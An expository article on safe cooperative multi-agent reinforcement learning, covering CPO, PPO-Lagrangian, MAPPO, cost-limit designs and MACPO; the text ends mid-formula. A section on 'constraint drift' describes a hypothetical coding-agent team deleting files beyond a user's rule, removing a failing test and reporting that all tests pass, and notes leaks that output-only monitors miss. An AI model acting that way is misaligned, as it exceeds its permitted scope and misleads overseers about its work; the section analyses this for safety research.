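# Safe Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Teams of Agents

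## From one constrained learner to a constrained team

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent receives when something unwanted happens, such as a collision. The agent must keep its expected total cost under a limit. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents, such as several robots carrying the same load, receives a common reward.

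Research that combines safe reinforcement learning with cooperative multi-agent learning is recent. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) could cite only a few predecessors when it introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms for teams whose members must respect cost limits. Both extend older single-agent methods, and most of their difficulties are easier to understand after studying the single-agent case.

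### One agent, one limit

At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The quality of a policy is its expected return:

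$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Putting the cost $C$ in place of the reward $R$ gives the expected discounted cost $J_C(\pi)$. A constrained Markov decision process, a model that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, is an ordinary decision problem of this kind plus a cost and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

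There may be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. The excess $e=J_C-d$ is positive when the policy's cost is above the limit and negative when it is below.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used episodes of 1,000 steps, assigned a cost of 1 to every unsafe step without discounting, and set $d=25$. An agent that has 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of four, and none in the other three, meets that limit exactly. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list stricter constraints, such as a bound on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, but most algorithms in the area constrain the average.

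Subtracting a fixed fine from the reward may not prevent unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays for each collision, so reckless driving is profitable if the trips pay well enough. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The right fine is also hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran up enormous safety costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

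Under a constraint, the best policy may have to be random, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. This matters a good deal for teams. Suppose an agent chooses once between a fast route, with reward 10 and cost 1, and a slow route, with reward 4 and cost 0, under a limit of 0.3 on average cost. An agent that always makes the same choice must take the slow route and earns 4. An agent that takes the fast route with probability 0.3 earns 5.8 on average and stays exactly at the limit.

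### Small steps and the trust region

The two single-agent methods behind MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both improve a policy by repeatedly running it, recording what happens, and changing it slightly. They use the advantage to decide how to change it. The advantage of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is defined the same way with costs in place of rewards, so a positive value means the action is expected to lead to more cost than the policy's average.

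If a new policy $\pi'$ replaces $\pi$, its gain in return is exactly the average of $A^\pi$ over the states and actions that $\pi'$ will produce, divided by $1-\gamma$. But we don't know which states $\pi'$ will visit before we run it. The usual solution is a surrogate that uses the new policy's action probabilities but takes the states from the old policy's data. The surrogate is accurate for very small changes and gets worse as the two policies differ more, so the size of the step needs a limit.

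The usual measure of that size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In one state it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policies agree and grows as they separate. With two actions, moving from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a divergence of about 0.02, and moving from 50/50 to 90/10 gives about 0.37. The divergence is not symmetric, and papers differ in which policy comes first, but the order hardly matters for small steps. A trust region is the set of policies whose divergence from the old policy, averaged over states, is at most some small $\delta$.

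### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, adds the cost limit to the trust region. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return, subject to two conditions:

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The first condition adds the predicted change in cost to the measured cost of the old policy and requires the sum to stay under the limit. The second limits how far the new policy can diverge from the old one, so that the prediction stays accurate. For a neural network, Achiam and colleagues approximate reward and cost with linear functions around the current parameters, and the divergence with a quadratic. The resulting problem is small and takes little compute to solve. A line search then shortens the step if the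 sampled data still show a violation. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back, CPO ignores reward for that round and uses the whole step to lower the cost.

What does this guarantee? Suppose the update solves the problem above exactly. The new policy's cost can still exceed the limit, because the surrogate is only an estimate, but by no more than

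$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,M}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $M$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This is a real bound and a loose one. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ it comes to about $1400\,M$. The same paper contains an update that would never break the limit at all, provided that the first policy is feasible, but its steps are too small to be of use when $\gamma$ is near 1. CPO as people run it is an approximation to that update, and the authors accordingly claim only near-satisfaction of the constraint at each iteration.

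### The PPO clip and PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In its original form it has no costs. It replaces the trust region with something much simpler to program. Let $r=\pi_{new}(a|s)/\pi_{old}(a|s)$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and let $A$ be the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average over the data of

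$$\min\big(r\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function cuts $r$ off at the two ends of the interval, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose an action has advantage $+1$. Raising its probability improves the objective until $r$ reaches 1.2. At $r=1.5$ the value is still 1.2, so there is nothing to gain by going further. For an action with advantage $-1$ the objective stops improving once $r$ has fallen to 0.8. Taking the minimum matters in the opposite case, where an update has made a bad action more likely. At $r=1.5$ and $A=-1$ the value is $-1.5$ and not $-1.2$, so the full penalty stays in place and pulls the policy back.

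The clip removes the incentive for a large step, but it sets no hard bound on the KL divergence. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as approximating a trust region without the second-order computation that a true trust region needs. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$, 0.74 with their best KL penalty, and $-0.39$ with neither, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1.

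PPO-Lagrangian brings the cost limit back in as a price. It turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ this is ordinary training on the reward $R-\lambda C$, which PPO can do without modification. After each round the algorithm measures the excess and moves the price, with a learning rate $\eta$:

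$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,e)$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls towards zero while the policy is within it. In the two-route example, the correct multiplier is 6, since $10-6=4$ makes the routes equally good. Below 6 the penalised agent always prefers the fast route, and above 6 it always prefers the slow one. The multiplier and the policy therefore tend to oscillate together around their correct values.

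This scheme doesn't guarantee that the policy stays under the limit during training, because $\lambda$ is adjusted only after the cost has appeared. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a multiplier method that used the same trust region steps. They found that CPO held the cost close to the limit, while the multiplier method overshot and undershot it. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the multiplier method roughly satisfied the limit until about iteration 350. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could be adjusted.

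Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested both families on 18 harder navigation tasks, and the ranking reversed. They scaled the results so that PPO without constraints scored 1 on every measure. CPO kept 0.78 of the return but also 0.59 of the cost above the limit. PPO-Lagrangian cut that excess cost to 0.03 but kept only 0.24 of the return. These results are too weak to establish either method as the safe one. Ray and colleagues left out a learned predictor of failures that had helped CPO in the original paper, tuned the settings by hand, and used three random seeds for each result. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was also low partly because it made little progress on the tasks. With the four-legged robot, its scaled return was zero.

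### A team with a common reward

Now let $n$ agents act at once. Each agent $i$ chooses its own action $a^i$, the environment responds to the joint action $\mathbf a=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$, and everyone receives the same reward. A joint policy gives the probability of every combination of actions. In practice each agent has its own policy and draws its action without knowing what the others have drawn, so the joint policy is a product:

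$$\pi(\mathbf a|s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi^i(a^i|s)$$

This is a product policy. In the formula, each agent sees the full state $s$, as in the theory of Gu and colleagues, but real robots usually see only part of it.

When each agent sees only part of the environment, the standard approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in simulation, the training program can use every agent's observations. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. PPO fits this arrangement because it trains two networks, the policy and a critic that estimates $V(s)$, and only the policy is needed after training. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, gave the critic information about the whole team, left each policy with its local view, and called the result multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO. *An Introduction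 to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) contrasts MAPPO with independent PPO, in which every agent computes its advantage from local information alone.

How much the central critic helps depends on the game. In two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, Yu and colleagues recorded average scores of 23.9 for MAPPO and 24.0 for independent PPO. With five players, MAPPO scored 23.0 and independent PPO scored 20.8. The two methods were nearly level on most of their StarCraft battle maps. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) describes the critic as a way to steady learning while the other agents keep changing. None of this work involves safety constraints, and Gu and colleagues remarked that it was unclear how to build them into methods of this type.

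The model they used for the purpose is the constrained Markov game. In general form it is a tuple

$$\langle \mathcal N,\;\mathcal S,\;\mathcal A,\;p,\;\rho^0,\;\gamma,\;R,\;\mathbf C,\;\mathbf d\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal S$ the set of states and $\mathcal A$ the set of joint actions. $p$ gives the probability of each next state, $\rho^0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor as before. $R$ is the shared reward, $\mathbf C$ is the list of cost functions, and $\mathbf d$ is the list of their limits. The team must maximise $J_R(\pi)$ over joint policies that keep every expected cost within its limit. A cost may belong to one agent, as in Gu and colleagues, or to the whole team.

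### Two cars at a junction

Making each agent safe by itself does not guarantee that the team will be safe. Gu and colleagues give a counterexample in which two cars each decide to cross an unprotected junction, unaware of each other. A car trained alone learns to drive straight across, because the junction is empty and crossing violates no safety constraint. This policy passes any safety test that involves one car, but when both cars follow it together, they crash.

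Suppose cars A and B arrive together and enter independently with probabilities $q_A$ and $q_B$. If the cost is 1 when both enter and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is $q_A q_B$. Let the limit on the expected cost be 0.01.

Suppose first that both cars are cautious and enter with probability 0.08. The expected cost is 0.0064, below the limit of 0.01. Car A calculates that if B stays at 0.08, A can raise its own probability to 0.125 without exceeding the limit. Car B makes the same calculation about A. When both update, the expected cost rises to 0.0156, more than 50% above the limit, because each car assumed the other's policy would stay fixed. The first thing a team adds to the constrained problem is that every agent's cost depends on the other agents' policies, which are also changing. The effects can be delayed. Gu and colleagues mention a car that runs a red light and endangers nobody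 at that moment, but disturbs traffic in a way that causes hazards later.

A team cost also does not show which agent caused it. Let A be a reckless driver with $q_A=0.5$ and B a timid one with $q_B=0.02$, so that the expected cost is $q_Aq_B=0.01$. Lowering $q_A$ by 0.01 reduces the expected cost by 0.0002, while lowering $q_B$ by the same amount reduces it by 0.005, twenty-five times as much. By this measure the timid driver is the one to correct, which most people would find odd. Removing either car, however, reduces the cost to zero, so by that measure the two drivers are equally to blame. An algorithm that has only the collision signal therefore needs a rule for assigning credit, and different rules will lead the drivers to learn different behavior.

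The remaining difficulty is that a product policy, in which agents draw their actions independently, cannot produce some joint behaviours. It can always let A go first, which needs no randomness and never causes a crash. But if fairness also requires that neither car wait more than half the time, the cars need to coordinate. A joint policy can do this by tossing one coin for both cars, sending A on heads and B on tails. Each car then waits half the time, and the expected number of crashes is zero. Independent cars would each have to enter with probability at least 0.5, so they would collide at least a quarter of the time. No product policy is therefore feasible in this one-shot problem. Restricting the team to product policies can also create a duality gap, a difference between the value that the multiplier method computes and the best value that a feasible policy can reach. A traffic light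 would solve the problem at this junction by putting the coin toss into the state, where both cars can see it.

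## Per-agent cost limits and shared cost limits

At the junction, one limit covered both cars, because it takes two cars to crash. Gu and colleagues set up their constrained Markov game differently. Each agent $i$ has its own cost function $C^i(s,a^i)$ and its own limit $d^i$, and a joint policy is feasible if it satisfies

$$J_C^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C^i(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le d^i\qquad\text{for every agent } i$$

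In this per-agent constraint, the cost function $C^i$ depends only on the state and agent $i$'s own action. Another agent cannot raise $C^i$ in the current step, but it can move the system into a state where agent $i$ incurs costs later, as a car does when it runs a red light. Gu and colleagues argue that this formulation is realistic because an action's immediate effects are only local.

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, use a single cost $C(s,\mathbf a)$ that depends on everyone's actions at once, and a single team budget:

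$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\le d$$

This is a shared constraint. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, also bind the team as a whole, but they build the team's cost out of individual ones. Every agent has a cost $C^i(s,\mathbf a)$, and the limit applies to the mean:

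$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_C^i(\pi)\le d$$

They average costs over time and don't discount them, which makes no difference to the comparison here.

A designer chooses separately which actions a cost depends on and which agents its limit binds. Kushwaha and colleagues' general definition of a constrained Markov game leaves both choices open, since each agent has its own costs but those costs may depend on the joint action. They add that cooperative teams typically share their constraints, or at least that every agent aims for all the constraints to be met.

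### Costs that no single action causes

Suppose two robots draw power from a line that can supply only one of them at a time. The cost is 1 when both draw and 0 otherwise. Can we replace it with a charge $f$ for robot A's action plus a charge $g$ for robot B's? The charges would have to sum to 1 when both robots draw and to 0 in the other three cases. Adding the case where both draw to the case where both wait gives

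$$f(\text{draw})+g(\text{draw})+f(\text{wait})+g(\text{wait})=1$$

Adding the two cases where exactly one robot draws gives the same four terms, but now they must sum to 0, so no such charges exist. This problem arises with any capacity that several agents share, because each agent's use is harmless until the others use it too.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of three warehouse robots carrying one large rigid load. If the load hits an obstacle, it is hard to tell which robot caused the collision. To avoid the obstacle, one robot may have to push sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal, so the right correction differs between robots.

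Gu and colleagues' form $C^i(s,a^i)$ still works here if an overload shows up in the next state, for example as a tripped breaker. The environment can then assign the cost one step late, since a cost that depends only on the state fits the form. But the designer still has to decide which robots receive the cost. Assigning the full cost to every robot produces $n$ copies of one shared constraint, while assigning it to only one leaves the others free to cause overloads. The same question arises in Gu and colleagues' test tasks, where several agents each control some of the joints of a single robot that must not hit obstacles.

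Assuming that each agent's cost depends on its own action rather than the joint action makes learning simpler. It lets Gu and colleagues have each agent predict its cost from its own new policy, without knowing the others' new policies, as long as all the policy changes are small. Agents can't make these separate predictions when the cost depends on the joint action.

### Splitting a budget of 10

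Now suppose the team's cost is the sum of its members' costs, and the team limit is 10. Robot A works in a crowded aisle and must incur a cost of 7 to do its part. Robot B must incur 2. The total is 9, so the team can do the job under a shared limit. If the designer instead gives each robot a limit of 5, A is 2 units short and no feasible policy does the whole job, even though B has 3 units to spare. Splitting the 10 units between the robots works only if A gets between 7 and 8 and B gets the rest.

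If a team cost limit of 10 is split into individual limits that add up to 10, and every robot keeps to its own, the total cannot exceed 10. But the split also rules out combinations that the team limit would have allowed, and a bad split may rule out every useful one.

Interchangeable robots can still satisfy the equal split by swapping jobs. The limits apply to expected cost, and if A and B swap every other day, each averages $(7+2)/2=4.5$. They need a common signal, such as the date, to coordinate the swaps, just as the cars at the junction needed a shared coin flip.

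A shared limit has the opposite weakness. It allows a cost of 10 for A and 0 for B just as it allows 5 each. If the cost measures motor wear, A can break down even though the team stays within its limit. A limit on the average has the same problem. When ten agents must keep their average cost at or below 1, one of them may incur 10 as long as the other nine incur nothing. For a team of fixed size, limiting the average is equivalent to limiting the total. But if the team grows to twenty agents, an average of 1 permits a total of 20, while a limit on the total stays at 10. People who share a building with the robots would presumably care about the total.

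A designer can also combine per-agent and shared limits. With a team limit of 10 and a limit of 8 for each robot, costs of 7 and 2 are allowed but costs of 10 and 0 are not. Zheng and colleagues allow for this by giving individual constraints their own multipliers alongside the shared one. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) describes an older planning model with a similar structure, in which each agent solves its own constrained problem and the only link between agents is a cap on how many copies of each resource they can hold in total.

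Planning researchers have long studied how to split a shared budget among agents. *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022) describes an approach by Boutilier and colleagues that computes what each agent can achieve as a function of its budget, then allocates the budget in a separate step. According to *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), early methods that could handle many agents divided the total greedily or solved a simplified convex problem, while exact methods can handle only a few dozen agents.

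Suppose the team limit is cut to 8. A earns a reward of 3 per unit of cost, up to its 7 units, and B earns 5 per unit, up to its 2. Giving A 7 units and B 1 earns 26. Moving one unit from A to B loses 3 and gains 5, so giving A 6 and B 2 earns 28, the most possible. Such methods try to find this split. A shared limit allows the same result without setting a limit for each agent. With a single penalty of 3 per unit of cost, B still gains from using both its units, and A is indifferent, so it can stop at 6.

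### How the form changes the multipliers

In the Lagrangian methods, each limit needs its own multiplier. *DePAint* (2023) maximises the agents' average reward under a separate limit for each agent, so it has multipliers $\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^n$. In the first example, with limits of 5 each and both robots doing their jobs, A's excess is $e^A=7-5=2$ and B's is $e^B=2-5=-3$. A's multiplier rises every round until A gives up part of its job, while B's falls to zero. The shared limit has one multiplier and one excess, $e=9-10=-1$, so the multiplier falls to zero and neither robot is penalised.

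A single multiplier is simple to run but gives each agent little information about its own effect on the cost. In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the constraints depend on the joint state, and the training procedure subtracts the same penalty from every agent's reward. Zheng and colleagues argue that equal penalties for the obstacle make the three robots' corrections conflict, so their load gets stuck. They instead divide the cost according to each robot's influence on it, while still updating the multiplier from the undivided team cost.

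Separate multipliers also raise the question of whether an agent should be penalized for costs it causes to others. In MAPPO-Lagrangian, each agent weighs the team's reward against only its own costs. A car that runs a red light is therefore not penalized for the hazards it creates for later cars. Those cars incur the costs, so their multipliers rise and they learn to drive more cautiously. The team may end up meeting every limit even though the wrong cars changed their behavior.

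*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives each agent its own limit, but its agents take account of costs elsewhere in their neighbourhood, weighted by the multipliers of the agents that incur them. This deals with the red-light car, but it creates a privacy problem because an agent now needs to know other agents' multipliers. Dai and colleagues treat these as sensitive. Anyone who sees that a multiplier stays high can infer that its owner is pressed against its limit, and roughly how much reward the agent loses because of that limit.

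Dai and colleagues let agents exchange the true values of their multipliers only with immediate neighbours. Each agent also keeps estimates of other agents' multipliers, and these estimates provably converge to the true values. Restricting the exchange is useful when communication is limited, but it seems less effective for keeping the multipliers private, since agents appear to learn them eventually.

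With a shared limit, all agents have the same multiplier, which reflects only the team's combined cost relative to that limit. Kahe and Kebriaei have each agent estimate the multiplier from local information and prove that the estimates converge to a common value. Agents can then keep their costs private, but in this method each one still observes the full state and every agent's actions.

### Matching the form to the task

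Per-agent limits suit quantities that agents cannot transfer to one another. Dai and colleagues study wireless transmitters that each have their own transmission budget, and one transmitter cannot draw on another's leftover budget. The same holds for motor temperature and the safety of each car's occupants. Shared limits suit harm that cannot be assigned to a single agent, such as damage to a load that several agents carry together.

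A limit on the average suits fleet-wide totals. Kahe and Kebriaei mention networked microgrids, small local power systems whose operators must balance supply and demand and prevent overloads. They also mention battery life in fleets of electric vehicles, where an average seems a poor fit because a car with a flat battery gets no benefit from other cars' full batteries.

| | Limit for each agent | One limit on a joint cost | Limit on the agents' average cost |
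|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | $J_C^i\le d^i$ for every $i$ | $J_C\le d$ | $\frac1n\sum_i J_C^i\le d$ |
| Multipliers, with one type of cost | $n$ | 1 | 1 |
| Most that one agent can incur | $d^i$ | the whole budget $d$ | $n\,d$, if costs cannot be negative |
| Are individual shares of the cost visible? | yes | no | yes |
| Main risk | no feasible policy, if the split is bad | one agent bears everything, or all get equal blame | one agent bears everything |
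| Typical use | transmission budgets, batteries | carried loads | total load on a power network |

### Constraints in plain language

All of these forms take the cost function as given, and an engineer usually writes it by hand. Wang, Fang and colleagues (*Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, 2024) replace this function with an English sentence, such as an instruction to keep out of the lava. Their method, SMALL, never uses the true cost in training.

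It works in several steps. A large language model first condenses the instruction. A smaller language model then turns the condensed instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning. Wang and colleagues fine-tune this smaller model on triplets of sentences, so that two wordings of the same prohibition end up close together and an unrelated prohibition ends up further away. At every time step, a program describes in words what each agent observes, and the smaller model embeds that description too. Finally, a large language model answers whether agent $i$ has broken the rule, which gives a flag $v^i_t$ of 1 or 0. The predicted cost is

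$$\hat c^{\,i}_t=v^i_t\cdot\mathrm{sim}\big(E_{\text{rule}},\,E^i_{\text{obs},t}\big)$$

where the similarity compares the two embeddings. Wang and colleagues add up the predicted costs of all agents and weight the sum with one multiplier. In the terms used above, SMALL has individual costs and a shared limit. One side effect is that a collision which the model flags for both robots enters the total twice.

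Wang and colleagues tested SMALL on two sets of navigation tasks they built, one in a flat grid world and one in a simulated 3D world with three types of robot. Most runs had two agents and some had four, with three random seeds for each result. SMALL generally earned slightly less reward than MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents one after another, but it broke the rules far less often. This comparison is not very demanding, because MAPPO and HAPPO received the instruction's embedding as an extra input but no penalty for ignoring the instruction, so their training gave little incentive to follow it.

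The comparison with Lagrangian methods that learn from the true cost is more informative. On the hard four-agent task, SMALL's costs converged to a similar level, and most versions of SMALL did as well or slightly worse overall. Where SMALL did better, Wang and colleagues suspect that it wrongly classified some risky but high-reward moves as allowed under the rule, which would explain part of its success.

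They also removed parts of the method one at a time, on an easy task with two four-legged robots. The full method had an average cost of 5.8 and a reward of 11.6. Without fine-tuning, the cost rose to 10.5 and the reward fell to 6.3. Without the yes-or-no flag, the cost fell to 4.8, but the reward also fell, to 5.1, because similarity alone made the agents too cautious. These differences are plausible, but the spread around the full method's average cost was 4.2, almost as large as the average.

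A more serious gap for teams is that the 3D tasks scored only contacts with hazards. Wang and colleagues wrote all the instructions for these tasks around avoiding hazards to keep the scoring simple. Some instructions also told the robots not to collide with each other, but collisions counted only in the grid world. The 3D results therefore show that SMALL can turn varied wordings of one individual prohibition into a usable cost, but they provide little evidence about rules that only the team as a whole can break. Wang and colleagues leave larger teams and ambiguous or conflicting instructions to future work.

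### When the constraint gets lost on the way

SMALL applies the same written constraint at every step, but teams of agents built on large language models, which hand work to each other as text, may not. The position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a constraint in such a team can disappear before anyone computes a cost. Suppose a user tells a team of coding agents not to delete anything outside one folder. One agent summarises the task for the next and turns the rule into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. A third agent then deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass.

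Li and colleagues call this constraint drift: the rule still appears somewhere in the record but no longer governs the action that matters. They list five places where it can happen:

- an agent's memory drops or blurs the rule;
- permissions widen as agents delegate work;
- sensitive information passes through internal messages or tool calls;
- the logs no longer show why an action was allowed;
- optimisation for task success wears the rule down.

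A Lagrange multiplier cannot fix this, because it responds only to measured costs. If the monitor never registers the deleted test, the measured cost is 0, the excess is $e=-d$, and the multiplier falls to zero while the violations continue. Li and colleagues make the same point about constrained reinforcement learning in general, which usually assumes that the learner receives the constraint intact as a cost, a label or a preference.

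One proposal is to store each rule as a signed record outside the conversation and check every critical action against it before the action goes ahead. In training, runs that break a mandatory rule would not compete with runs that keep it, however useful their results. No reward could then make up for a violation, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty that a multiplier applies.

Li and colleagues tested a small part of this. They took 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in teams of language-model agents, and calculated what different filters would have caught. With no filter, private information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs. Counting messages between agents and writes to shared memory as well, it appeared in 68.9%. A cost function that looked only at final outputs would have missed about three in five of the runs that leaked.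 Filtering the output would have cut leaks there to 2.9% of runs but left the overall figure at 68.8%. Checking the internal channels as well would have cut the overall figure to 5.7%.

These numbers are a good reason to measure cost inside the team, but they are weaker evidence for drift. A leak in an internal message looks the same whether the agents lost the rule during the run or never applied it to internal messages. The runs were also recordings, so nobody knows how the agents would have reacted to finding parts of their messages blanked out.

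In a second test, Li and colleagues searched for the best redaction policy on the same recordings. A run counted as admissible if at most 2% of the forbidden information leaked. On held-out runs, the strictest policy made every run admissible but also removed all the permitted information from the final output. The best policy made 98.3% of runs admissible and kept all the permitted information. This shows that a filter can distinguish permitted from forbidden fields in this dataset. The utility score mainly measured how much permitted information survived, not whether the agents finished their work.

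Li and colleagues support their other claims only by argument. They did not test delegated permissions, agents that replan after a refusal, rules that weaken under pressure to succeed, or reinforcement learning on live agents, and they use the coding team with the deleted test only as an illustration.

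## How MACPO updates one agent at a time within its cost limits

MACPO extends CPO to a team with per-agent cost limits. If every agent ran CPO separately, each would, like the two cars at the junction, predict the effect of its new policy using its teammates' current policies, which are about to change. Gu and colleagues instead have the agents update one at a time within each round, so each can account for the changes its teammates have already made. The idea comes from HATRPO, a trust region method that Kuba and colleagues designed for teams without cost limits.

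### Splitting the team's advantage

Taking turns works because the advantage of a joint action splits exactly into one part per agent. For two agents,

$$A(s,a^1,a^2)=A^1(s,a^1)+A^2(s,a^1,a^2)$$

Here $A^1$ is the advantage of agent 1's action while agent 2 still draws its action from its usual policy, and $A^2$ is what agent 2's action adds on top of that particular action of agent 1. To see why the split is exact, write $Q(s,a^1)$ for the average of $Q(s,a^1,a^2)$ over agent 2's policy. Then

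$$A^1(s,a^1)=Q(s,a^1)-V(s),\qquad A^2(s,a^1,a^2)=Q(s,a^1,a^2)-Q(s,a^1)$$

and $Q(s,a^1)$ cancels in the sum.

Suppose two robots, A and B, stand on either side of a doorway that only one of them can use at a time. The team earns 1 if exactly one robot enters, $-2$ if both do, and 0 if neither does. Each robot currently enters with probability 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.16. If A enters, the expected reward is $0.9\times1-0.1\times2=0.7$, which is an advantage of 0.54. B's advantage, calculated the same way, is also 0.54. If both enter, the reward is $-2$, which is 2.16 below the expected reward, but adding the two separate advantages gives 1.08 above it. The decomposition gives the correct total because B's part depends on what A does. A's part is still 0.54. If A enters, B's entering lowers the expected reward from 0.7 to $-2$, so B's part is $-2.7$ and the total is $-2.16$.

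With $n$ agents the same cancellation gives

$$A(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A^h\big(s,\mathbf a^{<h},a^h\big)$$

where $\mathbf a^{<h}$ stands for the actions of the agents before agent $h$. The identity holds for any reward function and any order of agents. Gu and colleagues contrast it with VDN and QMIX, two older methods for cooperative teams that rely on assumptions about the form of the team's value function.

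### One round of updates

A round begins with the whole team running its current joint policy $\pi_k$ and recording what happens. The algorithm then draws a random order of agents; from here on, agent 1 is the agent that moves first in that order, agent 2 the next, and so on. When agent $h$'s turn comes, the agents before it have new policies and the agents after it still have their old ones. Agent $h$ evaluates a candidate policy $\pi^h$ by its reward surrogate:

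$$L^h(\pi^h)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k,\;\mathbf a^{<h}\sim\pi_{k+1}^{<h},\;a^h\sim\pi^h}\big[A^h(s,\mathbf a^{<h},a^h)\big]$$

The states come from the old policy, as in CPO, but the earlier agents' actions come from their new policies.

In the doorway example, suppose A updates first and raises its probability of entering from 0.1 to 0.9. (No trust region would allow such a large step, but it makes the effect easy to see.) If B made the same change at the same time, the expected reward would fall from 0.16 to $-1.44$. With sequential updates, B instead computes its advantages by averaging over A's new policy, which gives $-2.34$ for entering and $+0.26$ for waiting. B should therefore enter less often, and if it stops entering, the team's expected reward rises to 0.9.

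The recorded data contain only actions from the old policies, so MACPO reweights them. It starts with the estimated advantage of each recorded joint action and, after each agent's update, multiplies it by the ratio of the new to the old probability of that agent's recorded action. One estimate of the joint advantage is enough for all agents, because the earlier agents' parts of it do not depend on agent $h$'s choice, and the later agents' parts average to zero under their old policies.

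This saves a lot of estimation but adds noise. In a team of ten, the last agent's data are weighted by a product of nine ratios. If each ratio is 1.2, the product is about 5.2, and if each is 0.8, it is about 0.13. A few records can therefore dominate the last agent's update, which is a reason to keep each agent's step small even apart from safety.

### The cost lemma

For cost, Gu and colleagues use a simpler surrogate, which depends on the agent's own new policy and nobody else's:

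$$L_C^i(\pi^i)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a^i\sim\pi^i}\big[A_C^i(s,a^i)\big]$$

Their lemma bounds agent $i$'s cost after the whole team has moved from $\pi_k$ to a new joint policy $\pi$:

$$J_C^i(\pi)\;\le\;J_C^i(\pi_k)+L_C^i(\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}(\pi_k^h,\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

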